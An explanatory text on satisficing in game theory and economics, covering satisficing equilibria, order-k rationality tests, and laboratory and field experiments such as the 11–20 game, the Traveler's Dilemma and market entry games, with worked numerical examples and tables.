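In Dutta and Radner's model, practically none of the firms that remain after a long time are maximising the value of their dividends, so an economist would be wrong to assume that the oldest firms are maximisers. The owners of the short-lived firms have not made a mistake, since they took out their money when it was worth most to them.

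### Weighing merits against costs

In *Satisficing Equilibria*, Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002) propose satisficing as a separate standard of rationality, rather than justifying it as a form of optimising. Under this standard, an option is good enough if its merits at least make up for its costs. They also reject Simon's thresholds as arbitrary, because it is hard to set a threshold that is both demanding and attainable without first finding the best option.

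In their formal rule, each option u has a selectability p_S(u), which is its share of the merits of all the options, and a rejectability p_R(u), which is its share of the costs. An option is satisficing if

p_S(u) ≥ b · p_R(u),

where a smaller b makes the rule more lenient. They then discard any option if another has more merit at no greater cost, or a lower cost with no less merit. They call the remaining options satisficing equilibria, which is a different use of "equilibrium" from Nash's.

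| Route | Share of merits | Share of costs | Result with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | fails |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | passes |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | passes, but B has more merit at the same cost |

Only route B remains. If b falls to 0.8, route A passes as well.

The merits and costs can include the interests of a group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stirling and colleagues count a short sentence for oneself as a merit and a long total sentence for the pair as a cost. Let α be the share of the costs that the players assign to joint silence, and β the share they assign to joint confession. They split the rest equally between the two outcomes in which only one player confesses. Stirling and colleagues reason that players who rule out joint confession should both stay silent, and players who rule out any other outcome should both confess. This gives joint silence a merit of β and joint confession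 a merit of 1 − β.

Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.4 and b is 1. Joint silence has a merit of 0.4 and a cost of 0.1, and joint confession has a merit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.4, so both are good enough for the pair. A prisoner who decides alone adds up the shares for each action. Silence has a merit of 0.4 and a cost of 0.35, while confession has a merit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.65. Only silence is good enough, so the prisoner stays silent even though the game is played only once.

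Optimisers can do this too if they care about each other. With the payoffs used earlier, where two cooperators get 2 each and a lone defector gets 3, a player who gives the other's payoff more than half the weight of their own does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. Stirling and colleagues would reply that this changes the payoffs, and so the game, whereas their rule lets a player's preferences depend on the other player's preferences. But their solution depends only on α, β and b, not on the length of the prison sentences, so a modeller has to decide separately how α and β should change if confessing saves ten years instead of one day.

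Choosing b is as arbitrary as choosing a threshold, though Stirling and colleagues suggest measuring how far players have to compromise by how much they must lower b to reach an agreement. They also acknowledge in a note that the satisficing set maximises a certain utility, even though its members need not be the best options.

A more serious problem arises because merits and costs are shares of a total. Suppose we add to the table a useless route D that costs as much as the other three together. The other routes' shares of the costs fall by half, so route A's cost drops from 0.6 to 0.3 while its merit stays at 0.5, and it now passes. Also, if b is 1 or less, at least one option always passes, even if every option costs far more than it is worth. Stirling and colleagues wanted to judge each option by its own merits and costs, and working with shares prevents this.

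### Different habits, same choices

It may be impossible to tell from people's choices whether they satisfice or optimise. *Order-k Rationality* (Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues, 2019; final version 2022) considers three ways of choosing that all lead to one of the top k options. Suppose there are five options and k is 2. One person examines any four and takes the best. Another goes through the options in some order and takes the first that ranks among the top two. A third samples three, then takes the first later option that beats them all, or the best of the sample if none does.

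Each of these people always ends up with the best or second-best option, and each could end up with either, depending on what they examine first. An observer who sees only the available options and the choices therefore cannot distinguish the three habits. An observer who also sees the order may be able to. For example, if the options appear in the order second-best, worst, best, third-best, fourth-best, the second person takes the second-best option immediately, while the third person samples three and takes the best.

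Two optimisers can also produce the choices of one satisficer. Suppose one person proposes four of five candidates for a job and another picks from these four. The proposer can leave out only one candidate, so at least one of the picker's top two is always available. If both people optimise, the job goes to whichever of those two the proposer prefers. Somebody who knew only the picker's ranking and the appointments would see choices that fit satisficing with k = 2.

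### A test for k

Barberà and colleagues also give a fast way to check whether a set of choices is consistent with a given k. Suppose roadworks close different roads on different mornings while the rest of the traffic stays the same, and one driver makes these choices:

| Morning | Open roads | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A |
| 2 | A, B, C, E | B |
| 3 | C, D, E | C |
| 4 | A, B, C | C |

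The first three mornings rule out k = 1, because an optimiser who took A on morning 1 must prefer A to B, but morning 2 implies the opposite. To check k = 2, we build a ranking from the bottom. The driver never took D or E, so they go last. We then look for a road that has at least n − 2 of the n open roads below it on every morning when the driver took it. Road C needs one road below it on morning 3 and has two, D and E, so it goes next. Road A needs two on morning 1 and now has C and D, and road B needs two on morning 2 and now has C and E. Every road has a place, so these choices are consistent with k = 2.

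Because of morning 4, road C now also needs A or B below it, and neither has a place yet. Roads A and B each still need two roads below them, but A has only D on morning 1 and B has only E on morning 2. No road can be placed next, so k = 2 fails. With k = 3, each road needs one fewer below it and all of them can be placed, so the smallest k that fits is 3.

Each pass either places at least one road or ends the test, so the test's running time grows only polynomially with the amount of data. A small change to the theory can remove this advantage. Barberà and colleagues prove that checking whether somebody always takes exactly the second-best option is NP-hard.

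The result k = 3 is not evidence that this driver satisfices, because any choices the driver made would have been consistent with it. With these open roads, the driver could have made 144 different combinations of choices. An optimiser could make only 19 of them, while 126 are consistent with k = 2 and all 144 with k = 3. In general, it takes at least k + 1 observations to reject k, and more if the sets of available options have little in common.

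Pradelski and Tarbush extend the test to games by applying it separately to each player and each combination of the others' actions. They find the smallest k for each player by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. They know of no suitable data, because the others would have to repeat the same actions while the player's options changed, which practically never happens with 100 drivers. An experimenter can avoid the problem by paying players according to a known table, which fixes their ranking of the actions in advance.

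### Thresholds and costs that fit anything

A fixed threshold is even harder to test than a rank, because a low enough threshold fits any choices. A driver who finds every road fast enough and takes the first that comes to mind could produce any of the 144 combinations.

Optimal search has the same weakness if the cost of searching is unknown. In the first example, someone who stops at 0.8 is optimising if a look costs 0.02, and someone who stops at 0.6 is optimising if it costs 0.08. An economist who infers the cost from the behaviour will always find that the behaviour was optimal. Conlisk makes the same complaint about much empirical work in economics: "Where the empirical arrow falls, there we paint the utility bullseye."

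Observing the search makes both theories easier to test. If a seller refuses offers of $14,000 and $14,800 and then accepts $15,500, a fixed threshold must lie between $14,800 and $15,500. We can then predict that the seller will refuse $14,500 for a similar house and accept $16,000. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin designed a laboratory experiment to study searches of this kind.

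To distinguish a satisficer from an optimal searcher, the experimenter must also set the cost of searching and then change it. If the cost of a look rises from 0.02 to 0.08, an optimal searcher who knows the odds lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 at once. A satisficer with a fixed standard keeps to 0.8, while one whose aspiration follows payoffs net of search costs lowers it only after some costly searches. Theories of moving aspirations can also make exact predictions. Bendor, Kumar and Siegel, in *Satisficing* (2011), calculated how often satisficers end up using each option in certain problems with random payoffs. They found that satisficing leads to optimal behaviour in the long run in one class of problems, and to sensible but suboptimal behaviour in the rest. Experiments on the second kind of problem are more informative, because the two theories predict different choices there even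 after people have had plenty of time to learn.

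## Do people in experiments satisfice?

An experimenter who sets the payoffs knows which option is best, and can sometimes watch people search for it. Caplin and colleagues recorded how students at New York University searched. Each option was an amount of money, written in words as a series of additions and subtractions. The amounts took effort to work out, but there was no ambiguity about which was largest.

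### Watching people search

In the basic version, 22 students made 657 choices from lists of 10, 20 or 40 sums, with no time limit. They missed the largest sum 38 per cent of the time and gave up $3.12 per choice on average. On the longest lists with the most complicated sums, they missed it 65 per cent of the time.

In a second version, 76 students had two minutes per list and received whichever sum they had selected at a randomly chosen moment, so it made sense to switch as soon as they found a better one. Of these students, 68 switched from smaller to larger sums much more consistently than they would have by clicking at random, which suggests that they worked through the options one at a time. Caplin and colleagues then estimated how large a sum had to be for these students to stop searching.

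| Options in the list | Simple sums | Complicated sums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These levels correctly describe about 86 per cent of the decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and 78 per cent with complicated ones, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. A rule of searching for a fixed time does much worse, because students who found a large sum early also stopped early.

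An optimal searcher who knows the odds also stops at a fixed level, but that level depends on the cost of a look, not on the length of the list. The students knew the odds because the instructions included a graph of them. At a level of $9.54, one more look gains 36 cents on average, and at $15.54 it gains 8 cents. If the students were optimising, working out a simple sum cost them 36 cents in a list of ten but only 8 cents in a list of forty, which is hard to believe. They more likely adjusted their standard to the best sum they could expect to find, which averages about $12 in a list of 10, $14 in a list of 20 and $17 in a list of 40.

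Because the payment moment is random, a new find is less likely to count the longer students search, so an optimal searcher should gradually lower their standard. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that students did this. The standards were lower than in the basic version for four of the six kinds of list, as optimal search predicts, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, in which Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eye movements, also reports a stopping rule that mixes features of optimal search and satisficing.

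### Asking for 11 to 20 shekels

In those experiments, no student's earnings depended on anybody else. In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) studied a game in which two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The best response is to ask for one less than the other player, or for 20 if the other asks for 11, so there is no pure Nash equilibrium.

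At Tel Aviv University, 108 economics students who had not studied game theory played once, each against a random classmate. Thirty-two per cent asked for 17, 30 per cent for 18, 12 per cent for 19 and 6 per cent for 20. The remaining fifth asked for less than 17.

Pradelski and Tarbush point out that such high requests are consistent with k-satisficing equilibrium for k up to 4. We can check this by working out which pairs of requests each k allows and how often those pairs would occur if we paired the students at random. The last column of the table shows a second version of the game, which 72 other students played.

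| k | Pairs allowed, out of 100 | Share of student pairs, basic game | Share of student pairs, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2% | 14% |
| 3 | 8 | 14% | 62% |
| 4 | 15 | 54% | 84% |
| 5 | 24 | 74% | 92% |

In the basic game, the theory with k = 2 does slightly worse than choosing three pairs at random. With k = 4 it does much better, covering 54 per cent of student pairs while allowing only 15 per cent of all possible pairs. But it leaves out the most likely combination, in which both students ask for 17. Each then gets 17 and would have done better by asking for 16, 18, 19 or 20, so the theory allows this pair only if k is at least 5.

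The second version is a harder test. Here a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. Since 20 was already the best response to 11, the change does not alter any ranking or the k-satisficing equilibria. Yet the share of students asking for 19 rose from 12 to 47 per cent, and k = 3 now covers 62 per cent of pairs instead of 14. A theory of where k comes from would have to explain why students seem less willing to accept low-ranked responses in this version.

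In fairness, the theory describes players who know what the others are doing, and these students did not. Against the class as a whole, the best request was 17, which earned 23 shekels on average. About a third of the students chose it. The average student earned 20.3 shekels, barely more than the 20 that anyone could have guaranteed themselves.

Arad and Rubinstein also asked the students afterwards to explain their choices. Almost all who asked for 18 or 19, and 77 per cent who asked for 17, described trying to stay one step ahead of the other player. The small minority who asked for 20 gave the explanation that sounds most like satisficing. They typically wrote that the bonus was unlikely and that they preferred the highest certain amount.

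### Rival explanations of the same requests

The students' explanations fit level-k reasoning, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they think. (Here k is the number of steps, not the number of acceptable actions.) A level-0 player asks for 20 without thinking about the other player, a level-1 player best responds with 19, a level-2 player with 18, and so on. Arad and Rubinstein designed the game to bring out this kind of reasoning, and 74 per cent of the students made requests that correspond to one, two or three steps.

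They might have stopped at 17 because each further step would have cost them another shekel for certain. To check this, Arad and Rubinstein had 53 students play a version in which every request below 20 costs the same three shekels, and 70 per cent still chose 17, 18 or 19. With k = 3, the rank rule allows every pair of requests in this version, because all requests below 20 that miss the bonus pay the same.

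Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, separated the number of steps from the size of the request. They put the amounts in a row of ten boxes and gave the bonus to a player who chose the box just to the left of the other player's. This is the original game when the amounts are in rising order. In the most extreme rearrangement, the row starts with 19, falls to 11 and ends with 20, so a level-1 player asks for 11 and it takes nine steps to reach 19.

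The 144 students in Zurich kept choosing high amounts such as 19, wherever the boxes were. Level-k reasoning cannot explain this unless many of the students suddenly thought nine steps ahead. The rank rule is consistent with these choices because, with k = 3, it allows only requests of 18, 19 and 20 in the rearranged game, apart from the combination of 11 and 20.

Goeree and colleagues attribute the high requests to noise. If other people's choices are scattered, asking for 19 gives up only one shekel for some chance of winning 20. Quantal response equilibrium uses this reasoning, since its players allow for one another's errors. Noisy introspection adds the same kind of errors to every step of level-k reasoning. Goeree and colleagues fitted each model to the original game and used it to predict choices in five variants, including three with amounts from 1 to 10. They also asked the students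 what they expected others to do. They scored the models on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and reproducing the observed frequencies exactly gets 100.

| Model | Score for choices | Score for expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, with costly errors rarer | 63 | 44 |
| Level-k reasoning, best version for choices | 60 | −5 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 79 | 66 |
| Noisy introspection | 81 | 64 |

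Level-k reasoning predicted the students' expectations worse than random guessing. It assumes that players expect everybody to be exactly one step behind them, but most students expected the others' choices to be spread over three to seven different amounts. The two best models do about equally well here, but noisy introspection better predicts how often a student repeats a choice. A k-satisficing equilibrium cannot be compared with these models as it stands, because it assigns no probabilities.

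Osborne and Rubinstein (1998), in *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, proposed another rival, sampling equilibrium. A newcomer tries every action once, each time against a randomly drawn opponent, and then adopts the action that did best. In equilibrium, the share of people who use an action equals the probability that a newcomer would adopt it. Like a satisficer, the newcomer needs no information about the others' payoffs, but picks the best result instead of the first acceptable one.

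In the sampling equilibrium of the 11–20 game, a newcomer adopts the highest request that earned the bonus when tried, or 20 if none did. They therefore adopt 19 exactly when they try 19 against somebody who asks for 20, so 19 and 20 must be equally common. Calculating the shares of the lower requests in turn, from 18 down to 11, gives the last column below.

| Request | Students | Nash equilibrium | Sampling equilibrium |
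|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6% | 5% | 31% |
| 19 | 12% | 10% | 31% |
| 18 | 30% | 15% | 22% |
| 17 | 32% | 20% | 10% |
| 16 | 6% | 25% | 4% |
| 15 | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| 11 to 14 | 13% | 0% | 1% |

Sampling equilibrium correctly predicts that most people ask for at least 17, but it gets the order of popularity among those requests wrong. The mixed Nash equilibrium puts half of all requests at 15 and 16, but only 7 per cent of the students chose those numbers. A tolerance measured in shekels does even worse. An ε-equilibrium first appears at a tolerance of eight shekels and contains only low requests until the tolerance reaches 18. In this game at least, ranks describe people's choices better than tolerated losses do.

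Results from one family of games are weak grounds for calling any model the best overall. *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players* (Wolff, 2023) reports simple games in which players want to avoid matching each other and none of the popular behavioural models predicts the most common pattern of choices.

### The Traveler's Dilemma

Kaushik Basu introduced the Traveler's Dilemma in 1994 to question what economists mean by rationality. Two players each claim an amount, and both receive the lower of the two claims. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty of the same size. A player always earns more by claiming one unit less than the other player than by matching the other's claim, so the only pure Nash equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. In experiments with a small bonus, most people claim amounts near the maximum.

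Pradelski and Tarbush analyse a version with claims from $2 to $11 and a bonus of $2. With k = 2, 14 of the 100 pairs of claims are equilibria, including all ten pairs in which both players claim the same amount. The theory is thus compatible with high claims, but it is equally compatible with low ones. Pradelski and Tarbush acknowledge that it would need to explain how players select among the equilibria.

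The fit is also worse than it first appears, because players who make high claims rarely agree on the exact amount. If one player claims $10 and the other $11, the second receives $8 and would have received more by claiming $7, $8, $9 or $10, so the claim of $11 ranks fifth. When both claims are at least $5, k = 4 allows only identical claims.

Changing the size of the bonus tests the theory harder. *Ten little treasures of game theory and ten intuitive contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) pairs games in which people play the Nash equilibrium with versions in which a change in payoffs leads them to stop. In its Traveler's Dilemma, players could claim between 180 and 300 cents. When the bonus was 180 cents, about four fifths of the players claimed the minimum, but when it was 5 cents, about four fifths claimed the maximum. The pure Nash equilibrium is the same in both versions.

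The rank rule correctly predicts the direction of this change. With a bonus of 5, only four lower claims beat an equal one, so k = 5 allows all 121 pairs of equal claims. With a bonus of 180, every lower claim beats an equal one, and k = 5 allows equal claims only up to 184. But optimising against realistic opponents also explains the change. If almost everybody claims 300 and the bonus is 5, claiming 300 earns at most a few cents less than the best reply, so people who claim the maximum may simply have a good idea of what others will do.

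### Asking people for their aspirations

Some experimenters ask people for their standards instead of inferring them from choices. In *Satisficing in sales competition*, Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2009) had 128 students in Jena each play one of two competing firms for 24 periods, with a new competitor each period. Demand could be weak, medium or strong. For each case, the students chose how much to sell, predicted the competitor's sales and named a profit they aspired to. If that profit was more than their sales and prediction would allow, they had to revise one of the three numbers. In the second half of the experiment, they still saw a warning about such conflicts but could continue without revising.

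Most participants continued to satisfice in the second half, and when their numbers conflicted, they tended to revise the aspiration rather than the prediction or the quantity. This supports Simon's view that people lower their standard when it proves too high. The students had a financial reason to name realistic aspirations. Half of the time they were paid the highest aspiration they had achieved, and the other half their pay depended on how accurate their predictions were.

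But the test is easy to pass. With medium demand, the price is 24 minus total sales. A student who expects the competitor to sell 8 maximises profit by also selling 8, which earns 64. If the student aspires to 50, any quantity from 5 to 11 counts as satisficing, including the optimal 8. Berninghaus and colleagues treat optimising as a special case of satisficing, so their result cannot show that people satisfice instead of optimising. Average sales were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash equilibrium when demand was weak or medium, and were lower only when demand was strong.

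In *Satisficing and prior-free optimality in price competition*, Güth, Levati and Ploner (2008) distinguished satisficing from optimising. Participants acting as sellers set prices, listed what the other sellers might do and named an aspiration for each possibility. They found that the sellers satisficed but did not meet even a mild standard of optimality, which did not require sellers to attach probabilities to the possibilities. In *Satisficing in strategic environments*, a later review of several such experiments, Güth, Levati and Ploner (2010) describe the evidence as only partly supporting their theory.

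Steffen Huck and his co-authors studied this question indirectly in 2007 by letting firms in laboratory markets merge. The merged firms then produced more than their competitors. The researchers attributed this to managers who still aspired to the profits they had made before the merger.

### Groups that know almost nothing

Satisficing should be most useful to people who don't know what game they are playing. Heinrich Nax, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Stuart West and Peyton Young created this situation in "Learning in a Black Box" (2016). Participants repeatedly decided how many coins to put in and then saw only their own payoff. They were in fact contributing to a common fund, but they did not know the rules or what anybody else did or earned.

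Participants searched differently after their payoff rose than after it fell, and they changed their contributions more after a fall. We would expect this if people use their previous payoff as their aspiration, as in Young's mood-based rule. Participants with full information about the game showed the same pattern. These results are good evidence that dissatisfaction drives search, but they don't show that people stop at "good enough", because someone looking for the best contribution would also turn back when payoffs fall.

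A much longer experiment by Daniel Friedman, Huck, Ryan Oprea and Simon Weidenholzer (2015) had two or three firms choose quantities for 1,200 periods. The players did not know how profits depended on quantities, but they could see every firm's quantity and profit. For about 50 periods they copied whoever earned most, and the price fell almost to the cost of production, as in Vega-Redondo's theory of imitation. Output then began to fall, but the players never learned to give best responses. Output kept falling past the Nash level, and the pairs ended close to full collusion.

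This is one of the more encouraging results for satisficing models, because slowly adjusting aspirations lead to a similar outcome in Dixon's economy and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A shorter experiment would have been misleading, since after 50 periods the evidence pointed to imitation and fierce competition. But in the later periods the players in effect punished rivals who expanded and then forgave them. People who understood the value of collusion would do this on purpose, and we cannot infer the players' intentions from the quantities alone.

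In 2017, Yutaka Horita and colleagues compared two models using data from people who played repeated dilemmas in groups. In one model, players repeat an action if its payoff exceeds the level they aspire to. In the other, whether players cooperate depends on how many others cooperated in the previous round and on what they did themselves. The two models described the data about equally well.

### Totals that look like equilibrium

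In a market-entry game, each player decides whether to enter a market that becomes less profitable as more players enter. Daniel Kahneman wrote in 1988 that the number of entrants came close to equilibrium in groups that could not communicate, and that to a psychologist this looked like magic.

James Sundali, Amnon Rapoport and Darryl Seale published a well-known version of the market entry game in 1995. Each of 20 players earns 1 by staying out, or 1 + 2(c − m) by entering, where c is the market's capacity and m is the number of entrants. If the capacity is 9, a pure Nash equilibrium has eight or nine entrants. With ten, each entrant would earn −1 and would do better by staying out.

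Groups that behave very differently can produce this total, so an observer who sees only that about nine players enter cannot tell them apart. Nine players might always enter while eleven never do. Everybody might enter with a probability of 42 per cent, as in the mixed equilibrium, which gives between eight and nine entrants on average. Or the players might be satisficers who are content with a payoff of 1. If too many enter at first and the dissatisfied leave one at a time, the number of entrants settles at exactly nine.

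A change in capacity can separate optimisers from satisficers. If capacity rises from 9 to 15, optimisers should enter until there are 14 or 15 entrants. Satisficers should not react, since the nine inside now earn 13 each and those outside still get the 1 they are content with. In the experiment, capacity changed from round to round and the number of entrants followed it closely. This rules out a fixed standard equal to the payoff for staying out, but not a standard that rises when the market grows.

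Individual choices are more informative than totals. In 2005, John Duffy and Ed Hopkins found that groups with full information, given enough rounds, tended to split into players who always entered and players who never did, as in a pure equilibrium. Reinhard Selten and his co-authors found no such split in a 2007 commuting experiment. In every round, 18 participants chose between a main road that took 6 + 2n minutes and a side road that took 12 + 3n, where n is the number of drivers on that road. In equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road, 6 take the side road, and every trip lasts 30 minutes.

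The average numbers were very close to 12 and 6, but people were still switching roads after 200 rounds. Many tended to change roads after a slow trip, as a satisficer would. A smaller group tended to change after a fast one, apparently because they expected others to switch to their road. The players' departures from best responses largely cancelled out in the total, as the Shenzhen taxi drivers' did.

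### Evidence that people optimise

Some of the best evidence for optimal play comes from professional sport. A tennis player must serve unpredictably to the left or the right. In a mixed equilibrium, both directions must win equally often, because otherwise the server should use the better one more. Mark Walker and John Wooders tested this in 2001 with serves from ten matches between top players. They could not reject the hypothesis that both directions won equally often, although the players switched sides too often for their serves to be random. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied more than 1,400 football penalties in a 2003 paper and found equal success rates and no predictable pattern.

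But small samples cannot rule out a modest tolerance. Suppose a player serves 50 times to each side and wins about 65 per cent of the points. The difference between the two measured winning rates has a standard error of almost ten percentage points, so the test would probably miss a player who settled for a side that won noticeably less often. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders therefore used nearly half a million serves in a paper published in 2023. Winning rates on the two sides were very close to equal for men and somewhat less so for women, and higher-ranked players came closer to the theory. These results are hard to reconcile with players settling for a clearly worse serve.

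These players have practised one small game for most of their lives, against opponents who exploit their weaknesses. Researchers disagree about whether the skill carries over to other games. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers also played close to equilibrium in an unfamiliar card game in the laboratory. Wooders re-examined their data and found departures from equilibrium. In separate experiments, Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley found that professionals did no better than students.

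Ordinary participants can learn to optimise too if they get enough practice and mistakes are costly. In 1999, Monica Capra and her co-authors had participants play the Traveler's Dilemma for several rounds. Claims moved towards the minimum when the penalty was large, but stayed high when it was small.

Expertise does not always bring people closer to Nash equilibrium. When members of the Game Theory Society entered a Traveler's Dilemma contest with claims from 2 to 100, only 3 of the 45 who named a single number chose 2, the equilibrium claim, and 33 chose 95 or more. Against these opponents, a claim of 2 would have earned much less than a high claim.

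Higher pay has a smaller effect than many economists expected. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments in 1999 and found that incentives often made people's answers less scattered and improved performance where effort mattered. But they found no case in which higher stakes alone reliably eliminated a violation of rational choice. This fits Simon's account of satisficing, since a person who cannot find the best option will not find it just because it is worth more. But better pay should make people search longer if they stop early only because searching is tedious.

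### The data still missing

Pradelski and Tarbush point out that many existing experiments give players too few actions to measure k. With three actions, k = 2 excludes only the worst one, so almost any behaviour that is not perverse is consistent with it.

The 11–20 game has enough actions but does not separate the theories well, because quantal response and sampling equilibrium also predict high requests. Pradelski and Tarbush's game Double or Dozen would separate them better. Two brothers each write down a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers differ, the one with the smaller number receives that amount plus 12, and the other receives the number he wrote. If the numbers match, each receives double his number. With k = 2, the only satisficing equilibrium is for both to write 10. Nash, quantal response and sampling equilibrium predict low or widely scattered numbers.

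One round of this game would still not show whether k is a property of the person or of the game. To find out, an experimenter would have to observe the same people in several games and check whether a k estimated in one predicts their choices in the next. To test for thresholds, the experimenter could raise the best available payoff without lowering the player's current one. An optimiser should then switch, while a satisficer with a fixed standard should keep their current choice.

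The laboratory games described here also had only two to twenty players, whereas satisficing is most appealing in theory when there are hundreds or thousands. To fill this gap, experimenters would need to enlarge the group while keeping each player's information and incentives the same, and record individual choices as well as totals.
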